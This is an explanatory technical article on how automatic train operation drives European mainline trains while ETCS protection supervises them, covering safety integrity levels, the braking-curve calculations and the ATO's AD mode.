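# Automatic train driving without a safety rating, supervised by ETCS train protection

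## How are driving and protection divided on a mainline train?

Automatic train operation (ATO) equipment drives a train, applying power, coasting and braking to keep to the timetable and stop at the right spot along the platform. On European main lines, the ATO specifications do not class driving as a safety-critical function. A separate system, the European Train Control System (ETCS), brakes the train if it would otherwise exceed its permitted speed or run past the point where it must stop. Engineers develop ETCS to the strictest safety level that railways use.

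### Why sight is not enough

Steel wheels roll on steel rails with little friction, so trains take little energy to move but a long distance to stop. A train braking at a steady 1 m/s² stops in a distance of v²/2a, which is about 990 metres from 160 km/h and about 3.5 kilometres from 300 km/h. A train cannot swerve, and its driver cannot see that far round a curve, in fog or at night. Someone other than the driver therefore has to establish that the line ahead is free.

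Signalling provides the protection. Its core is the interlocking, equipment that locks the points (the movable rails at junctions) and stops signallers from setting two routes that conflict. Driving means choosing power and brake so that the train runs to time within whatever the signalling permits. For most of railway history, the only link between the two was a driver who saw a lineside signal and reacted to it, and drivers sometimes missed signals. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, recalls that trains passing signals at danger caused much concern in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s.

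Automatic train protection (ATP) compares what the train is doing with what the signalling allows. If the train exceeds those limits, ATP brakes it without waiting for the driver.

### ETCS and the movement authority

European countries built their own, mostly incompatible ATP systems, and ETCS is the common replacement. The European Commission's signalling regulation (2023) describes ETCS as the main signalling and control-command system within ERTMS, the European programme for rail traffic management.

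ETCS has equipment on the ground and on the train. Balises, transponders fixed between the rails, give each passing train a position reference. On lines with ETCS Level 2, a computer called the radio block centre receives the state of the routes from the interlocking and sends permissions to trains by radio. The onboard equipment consists of a computer, speed and distance sensors, a display for the driver and a connection to the brakes.

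The permission is called a movement authority. It allows the train to run as far as a stated point and comes with a description of the track, including speed limits and gradients. The on-board computer uses this information and the train's braking ability to work out how fast the train may go at each place and still slow down or stop in time. If the train goes faster than that, ETCS commands the brakes. The calculation is the same whether a person or a machine is driving.

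### What ATO adds

ATO also has a trackside part and an on-board part. According to the ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), which sets out what the railways want from the system, ATO "cannot operate in isolation" and may drive only where ETCS guarantees the train's safe movement. ETCS does not need ATO, and most main lines with ETCS use it with human drivers.

Railways use a grade of automation (GoA) to describe how much of a train's operation is automated. The table draws on the division of tasks in the ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023).

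| Grade | Staff aboard | Drives between stops | Guards against obstacles and people on the track | Ensures safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver | ETCS |
| GoA2 | Driver | ATO | Driver | ETCS |
| GoA3 | Attendant | ATO | ATO and external systems | ETCS |
| GoA4 | Nobody competent to drive | ATO | ATO and external systems | ETCS |

Automation takes over the driver's work without changing the protection, so the right-hand column is the same at every grade. The traffic management system and the interlocking are always responsible for a safe route, and the interlocking and ETCS are always responsible for keeping trains apart.

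But the driver does more than control speed. At GoA2, a driver still starts the automatic driving, checks that the track ahead is clear and takes over when something goes wrong. ETCS does not take on any of these tasks when the driver leaves the cab.

### One command, from timetable to wheel

A regional train is due to leave one station at 10:02 and stop at the next at 10:09. The traffic management system holds the timetable and passes it to the ATO trackside equipment, which sends the train two kinds of message. The *ERTMS/ATO System Requirements Specification* (European Union Agency for Railways, 2023) defines both. A journey profile lists the stops and their times, which side the doors should open on, and temporary conditions such as slippery rails. Segment profiles describe the track's fixed features: gradients, curves, speed limits, platforms and balise positions.

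The interlocking locks the route, and the radio block centre sends a movement authority to the ETCS computer on the train. That computer passes position data and its current limits to the ATO.

The driver checks that passengers have finished boarding and that nothing is in the way, then engages the ATO. The ATO calculates a speed profile that reaches the next station at 10:09 using as little energy as possible while staying within the ETCS limits. It then sends traction and brake commands to the vehicle's control computer, the train control and management system (TCMS), which typically relays them to the motors and brakes.

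If a software error holds the power on as the train nears a 60 km/h curve, ETCS still measures the speed, compares it with its own limit and commands the brake. None of this depends on the ATO. ERA's specification requires that a brake command from the driver or an on-board safety system take precedence over any ATO command, and that the ATO be unable to apply traction while the emergency brake is on. The ATO may not command the emergency brake.

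Those precedence rules are exported constraints, meaning conditions that a specification requires another party to fulfil, in this case whoever installs the ATO in the vehicle. The override therefore depends on the train's wiring and control logic as well as on ETCS, because a correct brake command does little good if the installation allows traction to be applied at the same time.

ETCS can only slow or stop the train. It does not intervene if the ATO stops 50 metres short of the platform, or runs slowly and arrives late, because neither breaks a limit that ETCS enforces. Punctuality and accurate stopping therefore depend on the ATO alone.

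### Safety integrity levels and "SIL 0"

Railway engineers grade a function by how often it is allowed to fail dangerously. The grade, called the safety integrity level (SIL), runs from 1 to 4, and each level corresponds to a band of tolerable failure rates. The tolerable failure rate is the highest acceptable number of dangerous failures per hour, abbreviated THR for a hazard and TFFR for a single function. The bands in the table below come from *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025), a study by engineers from European railways and their suppliers. The last column converts the rates into years of continuous operation.

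| Tolerable failure rate per hour | Class | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 11 to 114 years |
| 10⁻⁵ or more | Basic Integrity | 11 years or less |

A railway usually has functions at several safety integrity levels (SILs). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the Copenhagen Metro, where interlocking and speed profile control are SIL 4 and vehicle door management is SIL 3.

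Short explains that the calculated failure rate counts only random failures, such as a component wearing out. There is no accepted way to predict design errors, including software bugs, so the standards address them by prescribing how equipment is developed and checked, with more rigour at higher SILs. Short also tried to check whether SIL 4 equipment really fails as rarely as its number suggests. He compiled about 710 million equipment-hours from ETCS on-board units and four types of interlocking, with no known accident caused by an unsafe failure. Assuming one accident gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. With zero events observed, a 95 per cent upper bound would be about three times higher, still inside the SIL 4 band. These figures cover only accidents. Dangerous failures that hurt nobody are more common, and railways publish very little about them.

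Basic Integrity is the level below SIL 1. The November 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, applies the term both to safety-related functions that may fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour or more and to functions with no bearing on safety. The level was formerly called SIL 0, and people who speak of "SIL 0 ATO" are using the old name. An amendment to the railway software standard EN 50128, CENELEC's *EN 50128:2011/A2:2020* (2020), replaced every "SIL 0" in that text with "Basic Integrity". CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023* (2023) has since superseded EN 50128.

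The European ATO requirements classify automatic driving in words instead of by a safety level. Requirement ATO-OR-011 of the ERTMS Users Group reads: "The ATO function is not a safety critical system." It assigns any safety functionality that automatic driving needs to other safety systems, such as ETCS, and applies at all four grades of automation. The same document also names the TCMS as a system that could provide this functionality. ERA's specification likewise calls ATO a set of "non-safety functions".

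ATO-OR-011 is an instruction to designers, not a finding that ATO failures are harmless. If an analysis finds a danger in automatic driving, designers must put the remedy outside the ATO, but the requirement does not guarantee that there is anywhere else to put it.

### Why split the work this way

The tolerable failure rate for a function is first set by the worst accident that its failure could directly cause. Under the EU's common safety method, a failure that could kill many people may happen at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour for a failure that could kill someone but would affect only a very small number of people. Engineers may then allow a higher rate if an independent safety barrier could prevent the failure from causing the accident.

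Excess traction can derail a passenger train, so a driving function without a separate protection system would start with a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, in the SIL 4 band. Foreste and colleagues accept that ETCS completely and independently controls overspeed and running past the movement authority, provided its input data are correct. With ETCS in place, those two hazards no longer require the driving software to have a high SIL. ETCS speed supervision does not protect against other hazards, such as doors opening on the wrong side.

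Developing the driving software to Basic Integrity saves considerable time and money. Foreste and colleagues write that the SIL has "a very significant impact on the development processes, time and costs", and Basic Integrity is the cheapest class. Driving software also needs frequent adjustment, since operators want to tune it for new rolling stock, smoother braking or lower energy use. CENELEC's draft applies, as far as reasonably practicable, to modifications of safety-related signalling electronics, so changing ETCS software means revisiting safety work that is not needed for changes to a non-safety function. A supplier can therefore revise the driving software without repeating the full safety certification of the protection system, as long as the revision does not change the interfaces or the protection. The supplier still has to test the new version on the train and follow the development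 rules for Basic Integrity software.

The same freedom allows less predictable methods. Europe's Rail's *Yard to station automatic movement system analysis* (2026) suggests using artificial intelligence to improve the performance of its GoA2 application. An algorithm whose failure rate nobody can demonstrate is much easier to accept in the driving system than in ETCS.

### Where ATO over ETCS runs in December 2026

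Few main lines use ATO over ETCS. The GoA2 specifications entered EU law in 2023, and Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, says only "a few railway projects" have reached that grade. The best-known project, the Thameslink route under central London, predates the common rules. Drivers there have been able to hand over to ATO since 2018.

ETCS is still being rolled out, and ATO can only be introduced after it. Two recent projects cover ETCS but not ATO. Trains on the northern part of Vienna's S-Bahn trunk line have run under ETCS without conventional light signals since September 2026, according to Bahnblogstelle's *ÖBB nutzen ETCS auf Wiener Stammstrecke im Regelbetrieb* (2026). Network Rail's *East Coast digital milestone signals a new era* (2026) announces the first services to use in-cab signalling on Britain's East Coast Main Line, between Welwyn and Hitchin.

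GoA3 and GoA4 are still in development on Europe's main lines. The ERTMS Users Group's *Automatic Train Operation* records that specifications up to GoA4 went to Europe's Rail for further work at the end of 2023, and a demonstrator train has run on the Kopidlno line in the Czech Republic. Foreste and colleagues were still requesting design changes in December 2025, and the yard-to-station study of May 2026 treats unattended movement as still needing analysis and demonstration.

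Even at GoA2, weaknesses in the automatic control of the train led test drivers to step in during a freight trial between Sion and Sierre in Switzerland. DB Cargo's *Shift2Rail IP 5 ARCC Demonstrator data* found the concept viable but concluded that the railways still had to clarify which control responsibilities belong to the ATO, ETCS, the TCMS and the rest of the vehicle.

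## How does ETCS decide when to brake?

Several times a second, the ETCS computer on a train calculates how far the train would travel if the computer commanded the emergency brake at that moment. Once the train has no more than that distance left, the computer commands the brake. Most of the calculation consists of choosing cautious values for the train's speed, its position, the delay before the brakes take hold, and the deceleration they then deliver.

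The braking rules are in section 3.13 of SUBSET-026, the ETCS system requirements specification, and the European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains them. Baseline 2, an earlier generation of the specifications, had no common method for calculating braking distances, so equipment from two suppliers could give different distances for the same train. Baseline 3 introduced a common method.

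### The stopping condition

A train that slows at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds to stop from speed v. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2b. The distance left must therefore exceed v²/2b even if the brakes act at once, which they don't. If the train runs on at full speed for t seconds before it starts to slow, it covers a further vt. The train can still stop in time only while the distance left, d, satisfies

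d > vt + v²/2b

If the train only has to slow to a lower speed u, then v² − u² replaces v².

Take a train at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) with a guaranteed deceleration of 0.7 m/s² and a combined delay of 4 seconds. Braking takes about 1,411 metres and the delay adds 178, so ETCS must command the brake with at least 1,589 metres left. The result depends heavily on the deceleration:

| Guaranteed deceleration | Braking distance from 160 km/h | With 4 s of delay |
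|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s² | 988 m | 1,165 m |
| 0.9 m/s² | 1,097 m | 1,275 m |
| 0.8 m/s² | 1,235 m | 1,412 m |
| 0.7 m/s² | 1,411 m | 1,589 m |
| 0.6 m/s² | 1,646 m | 1,824 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1,975 m | 2,153 m |

Each 0.1 m/s² drop in deceleration lengthens the braking distance by more than the one before. Going from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s² adds 110 metres, and going from 0.6 to 0.5 m/s² adds 329 metres.

Overestimating the brakes is dangerous because a braking train loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance. Suppose ETCS assumes a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² and the brakes deliver only 0.6 m/s², one seventh less. After 1,411 metres, where the train should have stopped, it is still moving at about 60 km/h, more than a third of its original speed.

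### The emergency brake deceleration curve

Ignoring the delay, solving the condition for speed gives v = √(2bd). With b at 0.7 m/s², a train can stop within 1,000 metres from 135 km/h, within 500 metres from 95 km/h, and within 100 metres from 43 km/h. The emergency brake deceleration curve (EBD) plots these speeds against the distance to the stopping point.

ETCS calculates an EBD for each target ahead, which is a place where the speed limit drops or the train must stop. For a stop, the train should come to rest at the end of its movement authority. It must not pass the supervised location, which is at or beyond that point, even under emergency braking. The European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024), a manual for the agency's braking calculator, gives an example in which the EBD ends 150 metres beyond the end of authority.

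A real EBD is a chain of parabolic arcs rather than a single parabola, because deceleration varies with the train's speed and the slope of the track. The on-board computer stores a braking deceleration for each speed band, and the trackside sends the slope of each track section. The computer works backwards from the target, and at each point on the curve it adds the brakes' deceleration at that speed to the effect of the slope there. Each arc covers a stretch where this sum is constant.

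Even a slight downhill slope noticeably lengthens the braking distance. A gradient of 10 per thousand, a drop of one metre in every hundred, reduces deceleration by roughly 0.1 m/s² (gravity, 9.81 m/s², times 0.01). On that slope the example train slows at about 0.6 m/s² instead of 0.7 and needs about 1,646 metres to brake instead of 1,411.

The calculation also adjusts the slopes for the length of the train, since a long train can lie across several gradients at once. It also accounts for the wheels and motors, whose rotation adds inertia and so weakens the effect of a slope. If nobody has entered a figure for this rotating mass, the calculation uses a high one uphill, to avoid overstating how much the climb helps braking, and a low one downhill, to avoid understating how much the descent hinders it.

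All of this is hard to check with formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically. *A Subset of Requirements for Benchmarking of Tools*, written for openETCS, a project to build open models of ETCS, identifies braking curves as a big challenge for such models.

### From the curve to the brake command

A train that has reached the EBD needs full emergency braking at once, so ETCS has to command the brake earlier, at the emergency brake intervention limit (EBI). The gap between the EBI and the EBD allows for what can go wrong after the command and before the brakes reach full effort.

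ETCS first accounts for traction. If the motors are pulling when ETCS commands the brake, they keep pulling for a moment, and the train may speed up. Brake parameters from Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalisation programme, describe a trainset that takes 1.2 seconds to cut traction. At 160 km/h, it travels 53 metres in that time.

A railway can shorten this allowance by having ETCS cut the traction before the train reaches the EBI. Transport for NSW's *ETCS Onboard Equipment* (2025), the specification for trains around Sydney, requires this. ETCS can then assume that the motors are no longer pulling when the emergency brake comes on, so it can intervene later.

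The brakes also take time to reach full force, because most trains control them by air pressure and pressure changes don't spread and act instantly. ETCS replaces this gradual rise with an equivalent build-up time, treating the train as if it had no braking until that time has passed and full braking afterwards. The European Railway Agency's examples use 2.5 seconds for a high-speed train and 12.8 seconds for a freight train with slow-acting brakes. Build-up and traction cut-off overlap because both start with the brake command.

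Measurement error also adds to the distance. The on-board sensors may read slightly low, so ETCS calculates with a higher speed than measured. The agency's examples allow for an error of 2.98 per cent at 160 km/h, which gives about 165 km/h.

ETCS has an exact position for the train only when the train passes a balise. Between balises it measures distance using wheel rotation and other sensors, and the error grows. The standard performance requirement allows an error of 5 metres plus 5 per cent of the distance since the last balise that fixed the position, or 55 metres after one kilometre. For the emergency limit, ETCS uses the furthest point that the front of the train could have reached.

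With these allowances, the stopping condition becomes

d > x + v′t + v′²/2b

where d is now the distance from the estimated front of the train, x is the position error, and v′ is the measured speed plus the speed error and any speed gained before the brakes act. In the example, the speed error raises the braking distance from 1,411 to 1,496 metres and the delay distance from 178 to 183. One kilometre after the last balise, the position error adds 55. ETCS now has to act with about 1,734 metres left, 145 metres earlier than in the simple version. That still assumes level track, a single deceleration at all speeds and no acceleration during the delay.

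*ETCS Braking curves*, from the Czech signalling company AŽD, reports that ETCS can intervene on a train that is already braking hard enough to stop, say, 30 metres short of its target. It attributes the problem to two assumptions that make the braking curves more restrictive than they need to be.

Even the simple formula can make ETCS intervene on a train that is going to stop in time. For example, a train might be slowing steadily at 0.6 m/s² to stop 30 metres short of the target. At 72 km/h it is 363 metres from the target and needs only 333 to stop. But the formula assumes 4 seconds of delay at constant speed followed by braking at 0.7 m/s², which gives 366 metres. ETCS would therefore intervene, because the formula ignores the braking already under way. An automatic driver has to avoid such cases.

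### How much deceleration can ETCS count on?

ETCS can't use the deceleration that a train achieves on a good day. It needs a figure that the train will almost always reach. For trains in fixed formations, the calculation starts from the nominal emergency deceleration, which the train achieves under reference conditions with all its emergency brakes working. Two correction factors then reduce it:

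b = b₀ × Kdry × [Kwet + w(1 − Kwet)]

Here b₀ is the nominal deceleration, Kdry allows for variation on dry rails, Kwet allows for the loss of grip on wet rails, and w is a weighting between 0 and 1. The agency uses the term "gamma trains" for trains with stored values of this kind.

Emergency stops vary because brake pads and cylinders differ and components sometimes fail. Engineers can estimate this variation with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the stop many times with randomly chosen component performance. The infrastructure manager chooses a confidence level, and Kdry is the fraction of the nominal deceleration that the train will reach or exceed with that probability. At a level of 99.999999 per cent, one emergency stop in 100 million would fall short of that fraction.

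Wet rails have no such statistical model. According to the European Railway Agency, the physics of braking on them is still extremely difficult to model. Kwet therefore comes from track tests of the wheel slide protection, which works like a car's anti-lock brakes, on rails with a standard reduced level of grip. It reflects the loss of braking measured under that one condition, with no probability attached, and real rails can be more slippery.

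The weighting w lets the infrastructure manager allow for better grip. The full wet-rail reduction applies when w is 0, and none applies when w is 1. The default weighting is 0, and the default confidence level is 99.9999999 per cent, the highest that the agency's calculator offers.

A figure like 0.7 m/s² can be calculated from values close to those in the agency's example of a conventional passenger train. A nominal 1.25 m/s² times a Kdry of 0.72 gives 0.90. A Kwet of 0.88 lowers that to 0.79, and a downhill slope of 10 per thousand lowers it to about 0.69. Margins therefore reduce the train's nominal braking ability considerably before the computer makes its first comparison. If the infrastructure manager set w to 1, the same train on level track would have a braking distance of 1,097 metres from 160 km/h instead of 1,247.

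European railways divide responsibility between train operators and infrastructure managers, and the formula is divided the same way. The train operator is responsible for b₀, Kdry and Kwet, which describe the vehicle. The infrastructure manager sets the confidence level and w, which reflect how much risk to accept on the line. BSI's *Railway applications. Braking. Definition of ETCS brake curve parameters for gamma trains* covers only the vehicle values and leaves the trackside values to SUBSET-026.

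The confidence level is different from the safety target of ETCS itself. The on-board equipment has a tolerable failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which covers only failures to command the brakes when the input data require it. The confidence level measures how reliably the brakes then deliver the calculated deceleration, per emergency stop instead of per hour. A train can therefore overrun because its brakes underperform, even if its SIL 4 computer works correctly.

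Trains sometimes run with some of their brakes cut out. Under Transport for NSW's specification, the driver enters the number of affected bogies (wheel assemblies), and ETCS reduces the deceleration it assumes in proportion. With one bogie in eight cut out, 0.7 m/s² becomes about 0.61, and the example train needs about 200 metres more to brake.

#### Trains described by a braking percentage

A freight train may have different wagons every day, so nobody can calculate its deceleration in advance. Railways have long described such trains by their braked weight percentage, written λ. Each vehicle's braking power is rated in tonnes as its braked weight, and the percentage is the sum of these ratings divided by the train's actual weight. Whoever prepares the train enters the percentage, and ETCS converts it into a brake build-up time and a deceleration for each speed band. Trains described this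 way are called lambda trains.

The agency describes the converted values as mathematical artefacts without physical meaning. Engineers designed the conversion to match braking distances that the International Union of Railways (UIC) measured for a wide variety of trains. It is valid for speeds up to 200 km/h, percentages between 30 and 250, and lengths up to 900 metres for passenger trains and 1,500 metres for freight trains.

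No Kdry or Kwet exists for a train of this kind. Instead, the infrastructure manager sends factors that depend on speed and train length, and ETCS multiplies the converted deceleration by them. Another factor adjusts the build-up time. These factors are partly meant to make the ETCS curves fit the old signalling on the line, and they apply to every train with the same brake percentage, whatever its brakes are like. So nobody has quantified the reliability of the resulting curve, and it can differ between types of train. The railways could not agree on default values for the factors either.

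The agency works through five cases, all on a downhill slope of 10 per thousand. The last column below is the distance from the EBI to the stopping point, which is the agency's total minus the driver's reaction distances.

| Train | Speed | Braking data | Brake build-up | Distance at which ETCS must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed | 300 km/h | Stored deceleration | 2.5 s | 6,430 m |
| Three coaches | 160 km/h | Stored deceleration | 3.5 s | 1,529 m |
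| The same three coaches | 160 km/h | 143% | 5.0 s | 1,886 m |
| Freight, fast-acting brakes | 160 km/h | 130% | 5.0 s | 2,103 m |
| Freight, slow-acting brakes | 100 km/h | 80% | 12.8 s | 1,531 m |

The second and third rows describe the same train with the same brakes, but ETCS has to act 357 metres earlier in the third row because its data on the brakes is less precise. The freight train with slow-acting brakes needs as much room at 100 km/h as the passenger train does at 160 km/h.

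About half of the 1,529 metres in the second row is margin. The passenger train would stop in about 760 metres on level, dry track if its brakes responded instantly and slowed it at about 1.3 m/s², close to its nominal performance. The rest of the distance covers the slope, the build-up time, the speed error and the correction factors.

### The limits before the emergency brake

Emergency braking is uncomfortable, and it can damage both train and track if it happens often. ETCS therefore places several limits ahead of the EBI, each giving the driver or the ordinary service brake a chance to slow the train first. The European Railway Agency's handbook gives the following distances for one train that continues at 160 km/h towards a stop:

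| Limit | Distance before the end of authority | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | 1,745 m | The display tells the driver to start braking |
| Permitted speed | 1,364 m | The display shows that the train is going too fast |
| Warning | 1,275 m | A warning sound starts |
| Service brake intervention | 1,186 m | ETCS commands the full service brake |
| Emergency brake intervention | 1,098 m | ETCS commands the emergency brake |

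ETCS calculates these limits backwards from the brake interventions. The service brake limit comes early enough for the service brake to build up before the train reaches the EBI. This limit also depends on a second curve, which uses the service brake's deceleration and ends at the end of authority instead of the supervised location. ETCS may use the service brake in this way only if the train has the necessary connection and the infrastructure manager allows it.

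The permitted speed limit lies 4 seconds of travel before the first brake intervention, with the warning about halfway between. At 160 km/h, the train covers 178 metres in those 4 seconds. The delay in the simple example is the same length, but these 4 seconds give the driver time to react, in addition to the time the brakes need. In the agency's passenger examples, the indication comes 9 seconds before the permitted speed limit, so that the driver can apply the service brake and never exceed the permitted speed.

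Early limits reduce track capacity. A train runs undisturbed only if its movement authority extends beyond the indication point, so a longer indication distance keeps trains further apart. For the three-coach train, the indication comes 2,107 metres before the stop with stored deceleration values and 2,464 metres with a braking percentage. The choice of confidence level or correction factor therefore affects how many trains the line can carry.

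Drivers who learned on lineside signals have to adjust as well. A warning signal is fixed in one place, so a train with weak brakes has to approach it more slowly. Under ETCS, that train can run at the same speed as others, but it gets its indication earlier.

### Ceiling, target and release speed monitoring

ETCS applies different limits depending on what lies ahead of the train. It has three regimes, and a train may pass through all of them before it stops.

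Far from any target, ETCS uses **ceiling speed monitoring**. The permitted speed is the lowest limit that applies at that point and doesn't depend on the distance to a target. The European Railway Agency's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, part of a handbook for drivers, describes the display for a limit of 140 km/h. The speed pointer is grey up to 140, turns orange above it, and turns red once the train passes the intervention speed, when ETCS commands the service brake.

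The warning and intervention speeds are a few km/h above the limit, so that small overshoots do not trigger the brakes. Around Sydney, Transport for NSW replaces the European values with its own, setting the warning at 5 km/h over the limit, the service brake at 7.5 and the emergency brake at 10. Once ETCS there commands the emergency brake, it keeps the brake on until the train stops.

**Target speed monitoring** begins when the train reaches the indication limit for a lower speed or a stop. From then on, the permitted speed falls as the train approaches the target. In an example from the driver's handbook, a train with a permitted speed of 140 km/h approaches a 60 km/h restriction. At 941 metres from the restriction, the train does not yet have to brake and the pointer is white, but at 760 metres it has to brake and the pointer is yellow.

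ETCS calculates the single location where the train's measured speed stops being acceptable, rather than drawing a falling permitted-speed curve and comparing the train with it. It repeats the calculation as the train slows, so the limits always reflect the latest speed and position.

The last regime, **release speed monitoring**, covers the final metres before a stop. All the margins for delay and error still apply there and would reduce the permitted speed to almost zero well before the end of authority. On a line where new permission comes from a balise at the signal, the train might never get close enough to read the balise. ETCS therefore allows the train to approach at a low fixed speed, the release speed. In the handbook's example, the release speed is 30 km/h and this regime begins 51 metres before the end of authority.

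During this approach, ETCS no longer ensures that the train stops at the end of authority. If the train passes that point, ETCS trips it, applying the emergency brake at once. Protection depends on the distance between the end of authority and the supervised location. At 30 km/h, with a 4-second delay and braking at 0.7 m/s², the train needs about 83 metres to stop, so the 150 metres in the handbook's example would be enough. With only 50 metres, the same calculation gives a maximum release speed of about 22 km/h.

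The trackside can send a fixed release speed, or the on-board computer can calculate one. The computer first works out where it would detect that the train had passed the end of authority, which depends on the ETCS level. It then calculates the highest speed at which a train braking from that point would still stop before the supervised location. If the trackside sends a fixed speed, the engineers who chose it have to make sure the train has enough room to stop.

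## How does the automatic driver stay within the ETCS limits?

The ATO works out in advance where ETCS would apply the emergency brake, then plans its driving so that the train never triggers it. It gets most of the figures it needs from ETCS. If the ATO gets this wrong, ETCS normally still stops the train in time.

ERA's ATO specification, also known as SUBSET-125, sets out how this works. It covers GoA2 only.

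### The route and the timetable

A journey profile mainly lists segment profiles in the order the train will cross the segments. It also gives times for timing points, the places where the train has to stop or pass on schedule. For each stop, it states the minimum stopping time and whether the front, middle or rear of the train should line up with the stopping point. The segment profile gives the exact position of that point and the stopping error the railway will accept.

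The trackside can update the journey profile during the run to add or skip a stop, hold the train at a platform or change its route. If a new stop is too close for the train to brake in time, the ATO ignores it and reports back. The journey profile must also include all temporary speed restrictions that ETCS has, so the ATO can plan for them.

To use this information, the ATO has to locate the train. ETCS sends it a running distance count and the identity of the balises the train has just passed. The ATO looks up each balise's position in the segment profile and adds the distance covered since. A count may be almost 200 milliseconds old when ETCS sends it, and a train at 160 km/h covers 9 metres in that time. ETCS therefore sends time stamps with the counts, and the ATO corrects for the delay.

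ETCS also indicates which balises come next. If the next one is missing from the ATO's segment profiles, the two systems have different routes for the train, and the ATO has to hand back control. The infrastructure manager is responsible for keeping their descriptions of the track consistent.

### Three speed profiles and one command

ERA divides the driving into four functions. Three of them calculate speeds, and the fourth turns those speeds into commands.

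**Timetable speed management** finds the speed profile that gets the train to each timing point on time with as little energy as possible. If a train has seven minutes to reach the next station but could do it in six and a half, the ATO can use the spare 30 seconds to run at a lower top speed or to coast with the power off. It accounts for gradients, curves and tunnels, which affect how quickly a coasting train slows down.

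**Supervised speed envelope management** calculates the highest speed at which the train can run without provoking ETCS.

**Automatic train stopping management** calculates the approach to a platform to stop the train within a window around the stopping point. If the train stops outside the window, the display shows the driver whether it stopped short or ran past.

**Traction and brake control** uses the three results to command the motors and brakes. It also has to limit jerks and should avoid switching back and forth between power and brake.

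*Assessment of architectures for Automatic Train Operation driving functions* (Wang, Quaglietta and colleagues, 2022) points out that the specification is ambiguous about how these functions interact. The simplest approach would be to follow the lowest of the three speeds at each place, but ERA leaves the algorithms to the suppliers. Two compliant ATO units can therefore drive the same train differently.

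### Predicting the emergency brake limit

ETCS gives the ATO the point where the emergency brake would come on at the train's current speed. The ATO can't plan a stop from this point alone, because the limit moves as the train slows. An ATO that starts braking at 160 km/h needs a braking rate that will also keep the train clear of the limit at 120, 80 and 40 km/h.

ETCS therefore also sends the data it uses for its braking curves. These include the speed limits ahead, up to 50 gradient values, up to 10 guaranteed decelerations for different speeds, and up to 40 places where the available braking changes. The ATO uses these data to calculate the EBD in the same way as ETCS. It then estimates the EBI by adding the allowances for traction cut-off, brake build-up and speed error, which ETCS also supplies.

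The ATO uses the estimated position of the front of the train to stop accurately at a platform, but it needs the furthest possible position to predict the emergency limit. ETCS therefore also sends its position error.

The simple braking formula, in which ETCS acts once the distance left falls to vt + v²/2b, shows how much room the ATO needs. If the ATO brakes steadily at a rate a to stop m metres before the target, it has m + v²/2a metres left at speed v. It avoids an intervention if

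m + v²/2a > vt + v²/2b

at every speed on the way down. When a is smaller than b, the two sides come closest at v = t/(1/a − 1/b), and the condition becomes

m > t² / 2(1/a − 1/b)

The table applies this to the earlier example, with a 4-second delay and a guaranteed deceleration of 0.7 m/s². It assumes level track, no measurement error, service brakes that act immediately and no release speed.

| ATO's braking rate | Smallest gap before the target | Speed at which the margin is tightest | Braking from 160 km/h starts |
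|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m/s² | 14 m | 25 km/h | 1,989 m before the target |
| 0.60 m/s² | 34 m | 60 km/h | 1,680 m before the target |
| 0.65 m/s² | 73 m | 131 km/h | 1,592 m before the target |

ETCS intervened when the train braked at 0.6 m/s² to stop 30 metres short of the target. The train needed only about 4 metres more margin to avoid the intervention. Harder braking lets the train keep its speed for longer, but it has to stop further from the target.

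The segment profile can set how far before the end of a movement authority the ATO should stop the train. If that distance is 20 metres, the train in the example can brake at no more than about 0.55 m/s². An infrastructure manager who sets a shorter distance therefore makes trains start braking earlier.

### What changes in AD mode

The ATO follows a different rule in each of the three ETCS monitoring regimes. During ceiling speed monitoring, it must stay at or below the permitted speed. During target speed monitoring, it must not reach the EBI. During release speed monitoring, it must stay at or below the release speed.

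The rule for target speed monitoring lets the ATO exceed limits that a human driver has to respect. ETCS would normally respond with a warning and then the service brake. To prevent this, ETCS has a separate mode for automatic driving, called AD mode. In this mode, it does not apply the service brake when the train passes the service brake limit during target speed monitoring, and it silences the overspeed and warning sounds. ERA's *Automatic Driving (AD)*, part of its handbook for drivers, states that the speed pointer stays white even when the train has passed the service brake limit. The emergency brake at the EBI is then the remaining safeguard as the train approaches a target.

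The gain in capacity comes from braking later. In the earlier example of a train approaching a stop at 160 km/h, the EBI lay 266 metres closer to the stop than the permitted speed limit. An ATO that could run up to the EBI would gain six seconds over a driver who kept exactly to the permitted speed. On a line with a train every three minutes, that is about 3 per cent of the interval.

Most of those 266 metres allow for the driver's reaction time, which a machine doesn't need. Suppressing the service brake intervention adds only the last 88 metres, or two seconds. Near the stop it may add more, because the curves behind the two limits can have different end points. The real gain is less than six seconds because the ATO's service brake takes time to build up and the train must start slowing before it reaches the EBI.

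Capacity also depends on how consistently trains run. Wang and colleagues expect ATO to shorten the time between trains by reducing this variation, which does not require any train to brake at the last moment.

The drawback is that if the ATO brakes too late in AD mode, ETCS applies the emergency brake without first slowing the train gently, and the driver hears no warning beforehand. This doesn't weaken the protection against an overrun, because ETCS calculates the EBI without counting on an earlier service brake intervention. But more of the ATO's errors can end in emergency braking, and the driver has less information for judging whether the ATO is braking properly.

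The handbook is not entirely clear about what the driver should watch. It relieves the driver of responsibility for train movements in AD mode, but requires the driver to comply with any speed restriction lower than the one on the display. The driver learns of these restrictions from the signaller or a separate document. The trackside can send them to the ATO in the journey profile, but if it doesn't, the driver has to notice that the train is going too fast and step in.

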